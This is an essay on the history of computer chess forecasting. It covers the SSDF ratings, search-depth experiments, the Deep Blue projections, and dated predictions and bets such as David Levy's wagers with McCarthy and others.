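From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept a list that rated programs on thousands of games they played against each other. The association ran the programs on standard home computers. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020) gives the time control as two hours for the first 40 moves. In 2003 Shredder 7.04 became the first program on the list rated above 2800, according to ChessBase's *The first chess program to break 2800*. Rybka 1.2 led the list at the end of 2006 with a rating of 2902. The highest rating any person had reached by then was Kasparov's 2851, so AI Impacts gives 2006 as the year programs overtook the best human players.

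The association's later data, in SSDF (2020), put Rybka 1.2 at 2908 from 933 games, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Even the bottom of that range is above 2851. But the margin covers only chance in games between programs, not a possible difference between the SSDF and FIDE rating scales.

Elo predictions depend only on rating gaps, so adding 500 points to every program on a list would not change the predictions. Robert Hyatt of Cray Blitz made this point in the forum exchange that includes Laight's message, saying that some monkeys could easily have ratings over 2800 if they played only other monkeys.

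The association knew this and explained on its website, in a passage that Laight copied, that it had used several hundred serious games between computers and people to set the level of its ratings. It also admitted that such games became harder to arrange as the programs improved. *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a forum discussion, reproduces the corrections. The association lowered its ratings six times from 1985 to 1989, by more than 180 points in all, and by another 100 points in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. In December 1999, the program Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the list, and only 11 people in the world had a higher rating. The list now rates that year's leading version of Chess Tiger at 2594.

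Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the ratings were too high for the best programs and too low for the weakest, so moving the whole list up or down may not have been the right correction. The programs all had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better program could beat a slightly worse one more heavily than their results against people would suggest. If Tomic was right, Rybka's rating of 2902 overstated its strength against people.

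John Kominek, a contributor to the 2026 discussion, showed in an experiment how far such ratings can go wrong. He linked the ratings of several versions of the program Stockfish by having them play one another at low search limits. Above a certain limit, each version played only itself, with one side allowed to examine more positions. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3600. Yet Kominek noted that version 15.1 would beat version 10 heavily on equal terms.

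These problems affect the date less than the rating. The leading program passed 2851 in 2008 if the list was 100 points too high in the 2000s, or in 2002 if it was 100 points too low. Results against people support a date near the middle of that range. The list rated Deep Fritz 7 at 2759 at the end of 2002, when Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with Kramnik, whose rating two years earlier was 2770. The match was short and played on a different computer, but it gives no sign of a large error in the list. The list also left out special machines such as Hydra, which may have passed the highest human rating before any program on a home computer did.

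### A date for each criterion

| Criterion | Date | Deciding event | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One game against the champion | February 1996 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov in the first game | 1994 if 25-minute games count |
| A match against the champion | May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | 2006 for anyone who rejects the conditions |
| A higher rating than any person | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 reaches 2902 | 2002 to 2008, depending on the scale |
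| Reliable superiority | 2005–2006 | Hydra beats Adams, Deep Fritz beats Kramnik | No single event decides it |

The forecast error is the predicted year minus the year the event happened, so a negative error means the forecast was too early. For example, someone might have predicted in 1980 that machines would be better than people by 1990. The error is −6 years if winning one game was enough, −7 if the machine had to win a match and −16 if it had to be rated higher than any person. A forecaster who named 2005 was eight years late for the match but almost exactly right about when machines became reliably better than people.

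### Steady progress or jumps

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden leaps in the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. It assumed that ratings normally rose in a straight line and measured each leap in years of normal progress. It found one leap of about four years, in 2008, and none of ten years or more.

That figure comes from the year-end ratings. The best rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, or about 57 points a year. In 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, it rose by 303 points, equal to a normal year's progress plus a little over four more years' worth. Part of that rise came from hardware, because the association had moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time. AI Impacts quotes an earlier estimate that the average program on the list gained 120 points then, which would leave about 180 for Rybka's own improvement.

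After the leap, progress paused. The best rating was 3238 at the end of 2008 and only 3241 at the end of 2013. It had also failed to rise in 1986 and had fallen slightly in 1991. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the list would have done well across a 20-year span, but could have been several years out at any one moment.

The data are also second-hand. AI Impacts took the ratings from Wikipedia without checking them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) gives a similar series, but its compilers copied the figures for 1985 to 2019 by hand from a video. These weaknesses could make the ratings for single years wrong, but they could hardly explain a rise of almost 2,000 points.

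The best machine on any hardware improved less evenly than the machines on the Swedish list. In 1988 Deep Thought played at about 2465 to 2575 on the international scale, while the best home machine had a rating of 1993 on the Swedish list. That rating was about 200 points below John Nagle's figure for the best Fidelity machine that year, so home machines may have been further behind research machines than his figure implied. The list did not reach Deep Thought's range until 1998 or 1999, and Deep Fritz's match win came nine years after Deep Blue's. By these two comparisons, ordinary computers took about ten years to match a special machine.

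Much of that gain came from better programs. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, for a performance rating of 2898. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

### Engines in 2026

Chess programs, now called engines, have kept improving since then. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) became the first program on the Swedish list to pass a rating of 3600. That list closed at the end of 2023, but other testers still publish ratings. Pohl (2026) rated the latest test version of Stockfish at 3920 on 27 November 2026. Another group, CCRL (2026), had rated an earlier version at 4103 in February, in a form of chess with shuffled starting positions.

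These numbers do not measure an engine's strength against people. Pohl calls them "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines have become too strong to compare with humans. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that ratings will stop near 4000 because chess is a draw with best play, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing. The argument supports some ceiling, but 4000 is Friedel's own estimate.

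Games at material odds, in which the engine starts with less material, give a more useful comparison with people because the handicap that makes the contest even shows how far ahead the engine is. In 2008 the engine Rybka narrowly lost to Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705, when it gave up a pawn or played with a bishop or knight against a rook. In 2020 Komodo, another engine, started without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost 5–1.

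Leela has since done much better, partly because its developers trained versions to play with a piece missing. With an extra knight, the American grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game against Leela, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten fastest games, which gave each player three minutes plus two seconds a move.

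Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, lost 14–2 to Leela at the same speed with an extra knight. He then lost 9½–4½ with an extra rook, although he moved first in eight of the 14 games, Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He drew a match of even faster games in which Leela gave up its queen. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* described a $300 prize for the first titled player with a blitz rating above 2500 to come out ahead over 30 games against a version that gave up its queen for a knight.

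Longer time controls still help human players. Joel Benjamin, who had trained Deep Blue, played eight slow games against Leela in January 2025 with an extra knight. According to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he led 4–3 with one game left, so he could no longer lose the match. In November 2025 another 19 strong players played Leela in Jerusalem, mostly with an extra rook. The time control was 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concluded that even with that much time, an extra rook might no longer guarantee a master the win.

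## Experiments on computing speed, and the dates projected from them

Forecasters could judge how strong programs were from tournament results, but to predict when one would beat the champion they also had to estimate how fast programs would improve. Computers were getting faster every year, so programmers tried to work out how many rating points extra speed would add. In 1978 Jim Gillogly and Monroe Newborn each compared playing strength with computing power, as Heinz (2000) recounts in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. Newborn suggested that doubling a program's speed added about 100 points. But he compared different programs, so a faster one might also have been stronger because it had more chess knowledge built in.

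### Belle against itself

Ken Thompson avoided this problem by making Belle play itself. In an experiment published in 1982, he ran five matches of 20 games between copies of Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The matches covered depths from three to eight plies. The four-ply copy beat the three-ply copy 16–4, a gap of about 240 Elo points, and the five-ply copy beat the four-ply copy 14½–5½, a gap of about 170. Over all five matches, an extra ply added 246 points on average, and the gain did not shrink as the depth increased.

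Joe Condon and Thompson published a larger experiment in 1983. Six copies of Belle, searching from four to nine plies, played one another in 300 games, 20 for each pairing. The average gain was 217 rating points per ply, which put the nine-ply copy about 1,085 points above the four-ply copy. Belle usually searched about eight plies in tournaments. If the eight-ply copy is assigned Belle's tournament rating of 2203 and each extra ply adds the same 217 points, the four-ply copy would be rated about 1335 and the nine-ply copy about 2420.

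Each extra ply probably did not add the same number of rating points. Condon and Thompson noted that ratings at the greater depths grew more slowly than Newborn's rule predicted, and left the conclusions to the reader. Later writers disagree on where the slowdown began. Heinz sees a slight hint of it from six plies, Regan puts it beyond seven, and Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) put it beyond eight in *Deep Blue System Overview*.

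The results could disagree because 20 games are far too few to measure the gain from a step. If one copy of the program scores 15 out of 20, the best estimate of the rating gap is about 190 points, but by the formula Heinz uses for the margin of error, the true gap could be anything from about 40 to 480. Heinz reanalysed all the experiments of this kind up to 1997 and concluded that none had measured the differences reliably. He estimated that testing whether the gains shrink would take at least 1,000 games per match.

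Self-play may also exaggerate the gain, just as games between similar programs may have widened the gaps on the Swedish list. The deeper-searching copy of Belle could find nearly everything its opponent found and a little more, an advantage it would not necessarily have over a human player. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives a modern example. Versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, released about eight years apart, differed by 631 points in self-testing but by only 379 on a rating list that includes many other engines.

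Hsu, Campbell and Hoane wrote that later games against people and other machines had confirmed Belle's basic rate of about 200 points a ply. They also noted that, before Thompson's experiments, the Northwestern program Chess 4.5 had played more than one full class (200 points) better on a Cyber 176 supercomputer than on its usual machine, which was a tenth as fast. Each doubling of speed was therefore worth at least 60 points.

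### How much of the progress came from speed

The Spracklens, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, estimated in the early 1980s that 90% of the recent improvement had come from faster evaluation and 10% from better evaluation. They based this on experience, not measurement, but the Northwestern program's improvement on a faster computer makes it believable for programs of that period. Microcomputers in 1982 looked only a ply or two further ahead than they had in the mid-1970s, but this had helped them more than experts expected.

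Hitech is a counterexample because it was stronger than Belle but no faster. Belle could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Hitech examined about 120,000, but by 1988 its rating was 200 points higher than Belle's. The difference must have come from its chess knowledge and its way of searching.

A single software improvement could be worth a very large increase in computing speed. Quiescence search, which plays out captures before scoring a position, is a good example. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four more plies would have multiplied the work by up to a thousand, while quiescence search multiplied it by only two to four.

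Later comparisons attribute a smaller share of the improvement to speed than the Spracklens did. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty after Cray Blitz, compared two versions of it released 15 years apart. brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports that the newer version was 360 points stronger on the same computer. Hyatt's tests suggested that Crafty gained about 80 points for each doubling of speed, so a thousandfold increase in speed over the period would have added about 800 points, roughly two-thirds of the total gain.

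The Stockfish comparison gives a lower figure. Good home computers became about eight times as fast between 2013 and 2021. That speedup gave the old version 189 points, which is 50% of the gap on the rating list or 30% of the gap in self-testing.

These shares are not strictly comparable, because the programs, years and methods all differ. Dividing the credit between hardware and software is also somewhat artificial, because some software improvements became possible only with faster hardware. Selective methods that would have been too risky on a slow computer can work well in deep searches. For a forecaster in the early 1980s, the Spracklens' estimate was a reasonable guide to the recent past, but it did not show that better software would contribute as little in future.

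### The "brick wall"

A very different opinion had already appeared in *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a November 1981 post to the Usenet chess newsgroup. Citing Thompson, mclure wrote that brute force might recently have hit a "brick wall" in playing strength. Cray Blitz and Belle were barely masters, mclure added, and might not remain so once human masters had studied their games. A machine champion, mclure thought, would need a database of tens or hundreds of thousands of chess patterns to narrow its search.

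The remark is second-hand, and Thompson's meaning is unclear. He cannot have thought that machines would never win, because the same message gives his forecast of a machine champion within 25 to 30 years. A December reply, *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs* (Gillogly, 1981), suggests one explanation. Gillogly recalled calculating that his own program, Tech, could never search deeper than about 13 plies. Reaching that depth would take some 400,000 processors working together, and with more processors, the travel time of signals between them would become a limit. Gillogly thought the 13-ply limit was probably equivalent to the 11-ply limit Thompson had given for a program that did more work on each position.

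Thompson recalled in 2005 that in the early 1980s he had also roughly calculated that a program would need to search 12 or 13 plies deep to compete for the world title. If he held both views at the time, they would imply that brute force would run out of computing power just short of the champion's level, which would fit the phrase "brick wall". This reconstruction relies on a newsgroup message and a memory more than 20 years old, so it may be wrong.

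The calculation was accurate. Each extra ply takes about six times the speed, so going from Belle's eight plies to 12 takes about 1,300 times the speed, or roughly 210 million positions a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million in 1997 and searched about 12 plies, apart from the lines it extended. The supposed limit of 11 plies was wrong, because Hsu reached 12 with 480 special chips rather than hundreds of thousands of processors.

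Other programmers thought that deeper search would stop helping for a different reason, the programs' lack of chess knowledge. In 1990 Hans Berliner and three colleagues tested Hitech against Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed. Regan quotes their conclusion that deeper search without more knowledge would not lead to championship chess "in any foreseeable time". They also complained that projections had repeatedly overestimated the gain from deeper search.

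Hyatt described a typical gap in programs' chess knowledge in a 1993 Usenet discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, 1993). A passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop, may win the game if it has support, but the opponent may surround and capture it if it stands alone. To tell which will happen, a program might have to search ahead until both sides have moved all their pieces into place. In a recent tournament, Hyatt's program had created such a pawn, then tied up its own pieces defending it and was lucky to draw. Searching an extra ply or two would not have prevented the mistake.

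### Later tests of extra depth

Heinz's survey lists the experiments that followed Thompson's. The last column gives the gain for each extra ply, except where the experimenter varied time or speed instead of depth.

| Year | Program | Total games | Games per match | Average gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 100 | 20 | 246 |
| 1983 | Belle | 300 | 20 | 217 |
| 1988 | TechMate | 6,882 | 32 to 1,367 | 156 per doubling of time |
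| 1990 | Hitech | 1,056, with Lotech | 16 | 195 |
| 1990 | Lotech | 1,056, with Hitech | 16 | 232 |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 450 | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 120 | 20 | 228 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 480 | 80 | about 200 |

The averages agree surprisingly well for such small samples, and none of the experiments showed a clear decline. TechMate's gains shrank slightly at longer thinking times, but it played too few games at those times to establish whether the decline was real. The Turk's results improved a little from six plies onwards.

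Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that each extra ply of search helps a chess program less than the one before. Experiments had shown this decline in checkers and Othello, but in chess, a program searching one ply deeper than its copy kept scoring about 80%. They thought chess programs made so many mistakes, over such long games, that the deeper copy always had enough chances to win, which hid the decline. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, went further and called the straight-line results for chess misleading. Heinz agreed that the gains should shrink but did not think they had proved it.

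Newborn had tried another method in 1985, counting how often Belle chose a different move when it searched a ply deeper. He and Hyatt repeated the test with Crafty on 347 positions, up to a depth of 14 plies. Crafty still changed its choice about 15% to 17% of the time at each step from nine plies onwards, and Hyatt and Newborn (1997) concluded that deeper searches should keep improving play significantly. But a new choice may be only slightly better than the old one, so a steady rate of changes does not prove a steady gain in strength.

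Heinz finally ran an experiment large enough to answer the question. He set copies of Fritz 6, a commercial program, against each other in seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each.

| Depths in plies | Deeper copy's wins | Draws | Deeper copy's score | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 71% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 73% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 69% | 137 |
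| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 66% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 66% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 64% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 62% | 84 |

The gain fell by about half between seven and 12 plies, a decline too large to be chance. As the depth increased, the deeper copy drew more games that it would have won at shallower depths, presumably because its opponent had also become better at defending, but it did not lose more often. These results are for one program. Guid and Bratko later used three programs to examine more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that the rate of decline depends on the position and on the quality of the evaluation function.

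Thompson was therefore right that each extra ply would eventually add less, but he was wrong if he meant that brute force could get no further. Fritz gained 415 points between eight and 12 plies, about half of what 200 points a ply would have given but still a large improvement. Thompson's estimate of 12 or 13 plies also seems to have allowed for some decline. He thought Belle was really worth about 2300, so reaching 2800 in four or five more plies would mean gaining only 100 to 125 points a ply.

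Hsu, Campbell and Hoane disagreed in 1995, writing that the decline Thompson observed had not happened when faster machines appeared. Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played much better than the Belle experiments predicted for their speed. Deep Thought was between four and five times as fast as Belle, an advantage that should have been worth about 170 points at 200 points a ply, but its rating was nearly 350 points higher than Belle's. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane suggested selective search as one possible reason for the difference. Deep Thought followed forcing lines much deeper than Belle did, so its rating does not show that an extra ply was still worth 200 points.

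The prediction by Berliner's group is harder to judge. The group predicted that deeper search would fail without more chess knowledge, and nobody tested this, because Deep Blue's builders added a great deal of knowledge as well as speed. The prediction was still a poor guide to the date, since anyone who read it in 1990 would hardly have expected a machine to beat Kasparov in 1997.

### Trend lines

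To turn a gain per ply into a date, a forecaster must also assume how fast computers will improve. Suppose someone in 1980 had accepted Thompson's 12 plies and worked out that a machine needed 1,300 times Belle's speed. A machine would reach that speed in about 1990 if speeds doubled every year, or in about 2001 if they doubled every two years.

David Levy avoided this step by working directly from the programs' results over time. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), he took the best tournament performances by chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend. It reached the world champion's level in 1994, according to Jay Whitley, who opened the discussion that Phelps joined. In 1989, however, Levy's own guess was 2014.

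The line was only three years early for the match against Kasparov. Levy's choice of data may explain much of the error. A performance rating measures results in a single event. The best performance of the year is likely to include some luck, which can easily add 150 points over five games.

Ordinary ratings give a later date. Berliner's record of the best machines starts with MacHack VI, rated about 1440 in 1966–67, and lists Hitech at 2301 in December 1985. A straight line between the two rises about 45 points a year and reaches 2800 around the end of 1996. At that rate, a starting rating 135 points too high would make the projected date three years too early.

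The same method can be applied to Belle, whose rating of 2203 in September 1983 was 597 points short of 2800. At 40 points a year, Belle would close the gap in almost 15 years, in 1998. Correcting for the difference between the US and international scales, using the midpoint of Hsu's 1988 estimate, lowers Belle's rating to about 2118 and widens the gap to 682 points.

| Gain per year | Date starting from 2203 | Date starting from 2118 |
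|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 2003 | 2006 |
| 40 points | 1998 | 2000 |
| 50 points | 1995 | 1997 |

These dates run from two years before Deep Blue's match win to nine years after it. The middle row looks impressive partly because of hindsight. The best machines gained about 40 points a year over the four decades before they overtook the champion, but nobody in 1983 could have known that the rate would hold. A forecaster could have calculated a rate from past progress. Berliner's figures from MacHack VI to Belle give about 46 points a year, which leads to a date of late 1996 without the correction for the two scales, or 1998 with it.

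Forecasts based only on recent years could be badly wrong. The best machine's US rating rose from 2203 in September 1983 to 2550 in November 1988, or about 67 points a year. Kasparov's rating was then about 2845 on the US scale, so at that rate a machine would have matched it in early 1993. Progress then slowed sharply. In 1995 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane put Deep Thought 2, the successor they had built at IBM, at close to 2600 on the international scale. The original Deep Thought had been somewhere between 2465 and 2575 seven years earlier.

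A trend line also does not show why the machines improved, so a forecaster cannot use it to tell when the cause is about to change. The improvement from Belle to Deep Thought came largely from students and researchers building special hardware cheaply. The next step required a new chip and a large machine, which took much longer.

### A billion positions a second

In October 1990, Deep Thought's builders published their own forecast in Scientific American. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) described a successor with 1,000 chess chips, each examining at least three million positions a second. The builders expected to lose about two-thirds of the combined speed in coordinating the chips, which would leave a billion positions a second, compared with Deep Thought's 750,000.

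Deep Thought's builders projected a rating from this speed using the familiar rule of 200 points a ply. Each extra ply takes six times the work, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds a little under four plies, or about 770 points. The builders rounded this to 800 and added it to Deep Thought's 2600 to get 3400. They described this as 500 points above Kasparov's record, so they had evidently converted his rating to something like the US scale.

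Their conclusion was more cautious than the number, because they thought speed alone would be enough only for a "serious challenge" to the champion. With a long list of other improvements, they expected the machine to win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Deep Blue won the match in 1997, five years after that date, while searching about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed.

The 1992 date was wrong mainly because the team underestimated the work. Hsu had designed the chip for Deep Thought in about six months, but the new chip took more than three years. The old chip had about 36,000 transistors and only generated moves. The new one had more than a million, and it also scored positions and controlled part of the search. Chabris judged that 1,000 processors by 1992 was too much for a team of three, one of whom left in late 1990 and had to be replaced. The project was nearly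 cancelled more than once. Hsu did not send the finished design to the manufacturer until July 1995, and the first batch had a serious fault that required a second version.

The lower speed had several causes. Deep Blue had 480 chips instead of 1,000, and each examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second instead of three million. The chips could together have examined at most about a billion positions a second, but the machine sustained only a fifth of that. Hsu wrote in 1999 that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast. After the 1996 match, the team decided to spend the time on chess knowledge instead, because Kasparov had found and exploited Deep Blue's weaknesses.

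A fifth of the planned speed was enough to beat Kasparov because the original plan had a large margin, though a much smaller one than the builders had calculated. Deep Blue in 1997 was about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought, which let it search about three plies deeper. At 200 rating points per ply, its rating would have been some 320 points above Kasparov's, and it should have scored about five points out of six, but it scored three and a half.

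Regan has used the quality of Deep Blue's moves in 1997 to estimate its rating at 2850, plus or minus 190 points. If Deep Thought was at about 2520 on the international scale, Deep Blue gained roughly 330 points from searching three plies deeper, or a little over 100 a ply. The margin of error is wide and some of the gain came from better chess knowledge, but the figure is close to what Heinz later measured for Fritz at similar depths. The builders' main technical mistake was to assume that the gain per ply Thompson had found below eight plies would continue to 14 or 15.

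Another projection from the same starting point allowed for the decline. In *Speculation*, Robinson (1995) asked how strong a machine could be built within five years of the Deep Thought of 1990. Robinson started from 500,000 positions a second and a rating of about 2500, and took Thompson's results to imply a gain of only 40 points for each doubling of speed above that level. On those assumptions, a machine with 1,000 improved processors might examine 3.75 billion positions a second and reach a rating near 3000. No such machine appeared by 1995, and Deep Blue was still nearly 20 times slower than that two years later. At Deep Blue's speed, the same rule gives a rating of about 2850, which matches Regan's estimate. Robinson added that nobody knew how a machine with such an unbalanced style would do against the best grandmasters.

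By 1995 Hsu, Campbell and Hoane of the IBM team had also made a more modest calculation. They put Kasparov about 350 rating points above the Deep Thought he beat in 1989, and added 200 because he had studied its games beforehand. They reckoned that searching three plies deeper would close the 550-point gap. Each ply required six times the speed, so three required 216 times Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second. They therefore estimated that a machine would need to search at least 150 million positions a second to play Kasparov on equal terms. Deep Blue searched about 100 million when it lost to him 4–2 in February 1996, and 200 million when it won by a point in 1997.

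## Dated predictions, expert surveys and bets

Many forecasters named a year, often in a single sentence, without publishing a calculation. A few bet money on their forecasts. Anyone can check such a forecast if it is clear when the forecaster made it and which event would settle it.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known early forecast at a meeting of operations researchers in 1957 and published it the following year. They predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They pointed to the speed of recent research, but the programs were weak. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their summary, in which one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others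 knew "the rudiments of chess".

Simon and Newell's forecast was 30 years too early. López-Ortiz (1993) recalls in *Computer Chess* that the first person to lose to a chess program, in 1958, was a secretary who had learned the game an hour before. In 1967 the best program, MacHack VI, was still rated more than 700 points below a US master. No program of the 1960s could have come close to winning the world title, so the forecast's clause about the rules does not excuse the error, even though FIDE never let a computer compete for the title.

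Rapaport and Simon discussed the forecast by email a year after Deep Blue's victory (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that a machine would become champion, but it took four times as long as he had predicted.

### Levy's bets

Supporters of the next ten-year forecast lost money on it. In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during a conference on artificial intelligence, David Levy, then the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a leader in the field, replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that it would not. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.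 Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, put the stake at $1,250 at the time.

*Oral History of David Levy* (Levy and Newborn, 2006) is an interview that covers the terms of the bet again. Levy had risked more than half his annual salary of £895. He felt certain of winning, partly because he had easily beaten a program at another Edinburgh conference a few weeks earlier. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, was even more optimistic than McCarthy and wanted to bet that a program would beat Levy within five years. Levy thought that would be unfair to Papert, who agreed to bet £250 on the original date instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called Coko, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop.

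The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that until 1977 no program was good enough to be worth a formal match. Levy played the deciding match, scheduled for six games, against Chess 4.7 in Toronto in August 1978. He made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to find. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. With that lead, he tried a sharp, unsound opening in the fourth game and lost. He returned to quiet play in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, apparently counting the unplayed sixth game as a win for Levy.

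Levy thought the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was, so it had little chance over six games. He collected only £1,000, because Kozdrowicki refused to pay. McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter explaining that he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, but that the real progress had come from brute force.

The bets were at even money, so they show only that each of Levy's opponents thought a program more likely than not to beat him by August 1978, not which year they thought most likely. His opponents were also probably more optimistic than their colleagues, since anyone who agreed with Levy had no reason to bet against him. Levy's own stake is better evidence of what he believed, because losing it would have hurt him financially.

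Even after winning, Levy wrote in The Spectator in November 1978 that the world champion might well be a computer program "within a decade or two". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints an Omni magazine interview in which he was certain of a machine champion "in due course". Only the Spectator forecast can be scored, because the Omni one set no deadline.

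Levy renewed his challenge for five years instead of ten. According to Levy, Dan McCracken, who wrote programming textbooks, bet him $1,000 in 1979, but the Star Tribune reported in the early 1980s that nobody had accepted the new challenge. Levy's business partner, Kevin O'Connell, told the newspaper that Levy had avoided a ten-year term because his own company's programs would soon be able to beat him.

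The second bet ended in 1984 with a four-game match against Cray Blitz, the world computer champion, which Levy won 4–0. He had trained with another international master, Danny Kopec, and used what he called a "do-nothing" strategy. Müller and Schaeffer (2018), in *Man Versus Machine*, explain that programs of that era often weakened their own positions when an opponent waited patiently. But the score exaggerates Levy's superiority. Jeff Sahaida, an archivist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writes that Cray Blitz lost two of the games to hardware failures, although Robert Hyatt thought it would have lost them anyway. Levy remembered at most one game being lost that way.

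After that Levy stopped betting, because he saw that Belle and other machines were making serious progress. He offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and Omni added $4,000. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game within about ten years. Deep Thought did so four years later, against Bent Larsen. In *Chess on Chips*, a magazine article from about the same year, Levy expected that a microcomputer could beat Belle and Cray Blitz within five to eight years. In November 1989, a Mephisto microcomputer beat Deep Thought, which was stronger than either.

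Deep Thought won the Omni prize in December 1989, 21 years after McCarthy bet that a computer would beat Levy within ten. Levy played from London while the machine's moves came by telephone from Pittsburgh, and he lost all four games, as he had predicted. The $5,000 prize included $1,000 of his own money, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

The terms of Levy's bets are better evidence of what he expected than his interviews, because a misjudgement would have cost him money. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him within ten years. In 1979 he bet on five years, and after 1984 he made no such bet. But the bets covered only his own defeat, and his international rating in 1978 was about 2365, roughly 400 points below Kasparov's ten years later. A program could therefore beat him easily and still be far from the world championship.

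### The Fredkin Prize and a $50 bet

Edward Fredkin established his $100,000 prize in 1980, according to Peterson's *Silicon Champions of the Game* (1997). The prize set out in advance what a machine had to do, but it had no deadline, so it was not a forecast. Accounts differ on whether the $10,000 intermediate award was for the first grandmaster program or the first of international master strength. The actual test, described by Nagle and Hsu (1988), required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games. Deep Thought passed it in late 1988.

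Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane of the Deep Blue team shared the $100,000 prize in July 1997, as the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported. Kasparov was still disputing the conditions of the match, but the only requirement for the prize was that a machine beat the champion.

Steven Edwards, a contributor to the 1993 Usenet discussion that Phelps joined, made a much smaller bet on equally clear terms. In 1985 Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. Hitech did so in July 1988. Edwards then went double or nothing on a program becoming world champion by the end of 1995, either by rating or by beating the champion in a match. Deep Blue's match win missed that deadline by a little over 16 months. A $50 stake is weak evidence of how confident Edwards was, but the bet had a definite deadline and test, which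 most forecasts of the time lacked.

### Los Angeles, 1981

Craig Stinson collected several forecasts at a North American championship for the computer magazine Softline. Monroe Newborn, who had founded the event, thought a program could be world champion within five years. Michael Valvo, the tournament director, predicted it would take ten years, and the Spracklens predicted 15. Ken Thompson expected it to take more than 20, and some people thought it would never happen. The most common answer was around the year 2000.

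These forecasts almost certainly come from the November 1981 championship in Los Angeles, although later accounts often place them at the 1982 championship. Stinson's article appeared in January 1982, and Newborn photographed the 1982 championship in Dallas that October (*Game room at 13th ACM North American Computer Chess Championship*, 1982), so the forecasts must come from an earlier championship. The Los Angeles programme included a panel discussion on computer chess, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, and the message by mclure that gives Thompson's forecast as 25 to 30 years also dates from November 1981. Dating the forecasts to 1981 instead of 1982 makes each predicted year one year earlier.

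Each predicted date implies a rate of progress. In late 1981 the best programs were barely masters, so a machine had to gain about 600 rating points to reach 2800.

| Forecaster | Years from 1981 | Points needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 5 | 120 |
| Valvo | 10 | 60 |
| The Spracklens | 15 | 40 |
| Most common answer | about 19 | about 32 |
| Thompson | 25 to 30 | 20 to 24 |

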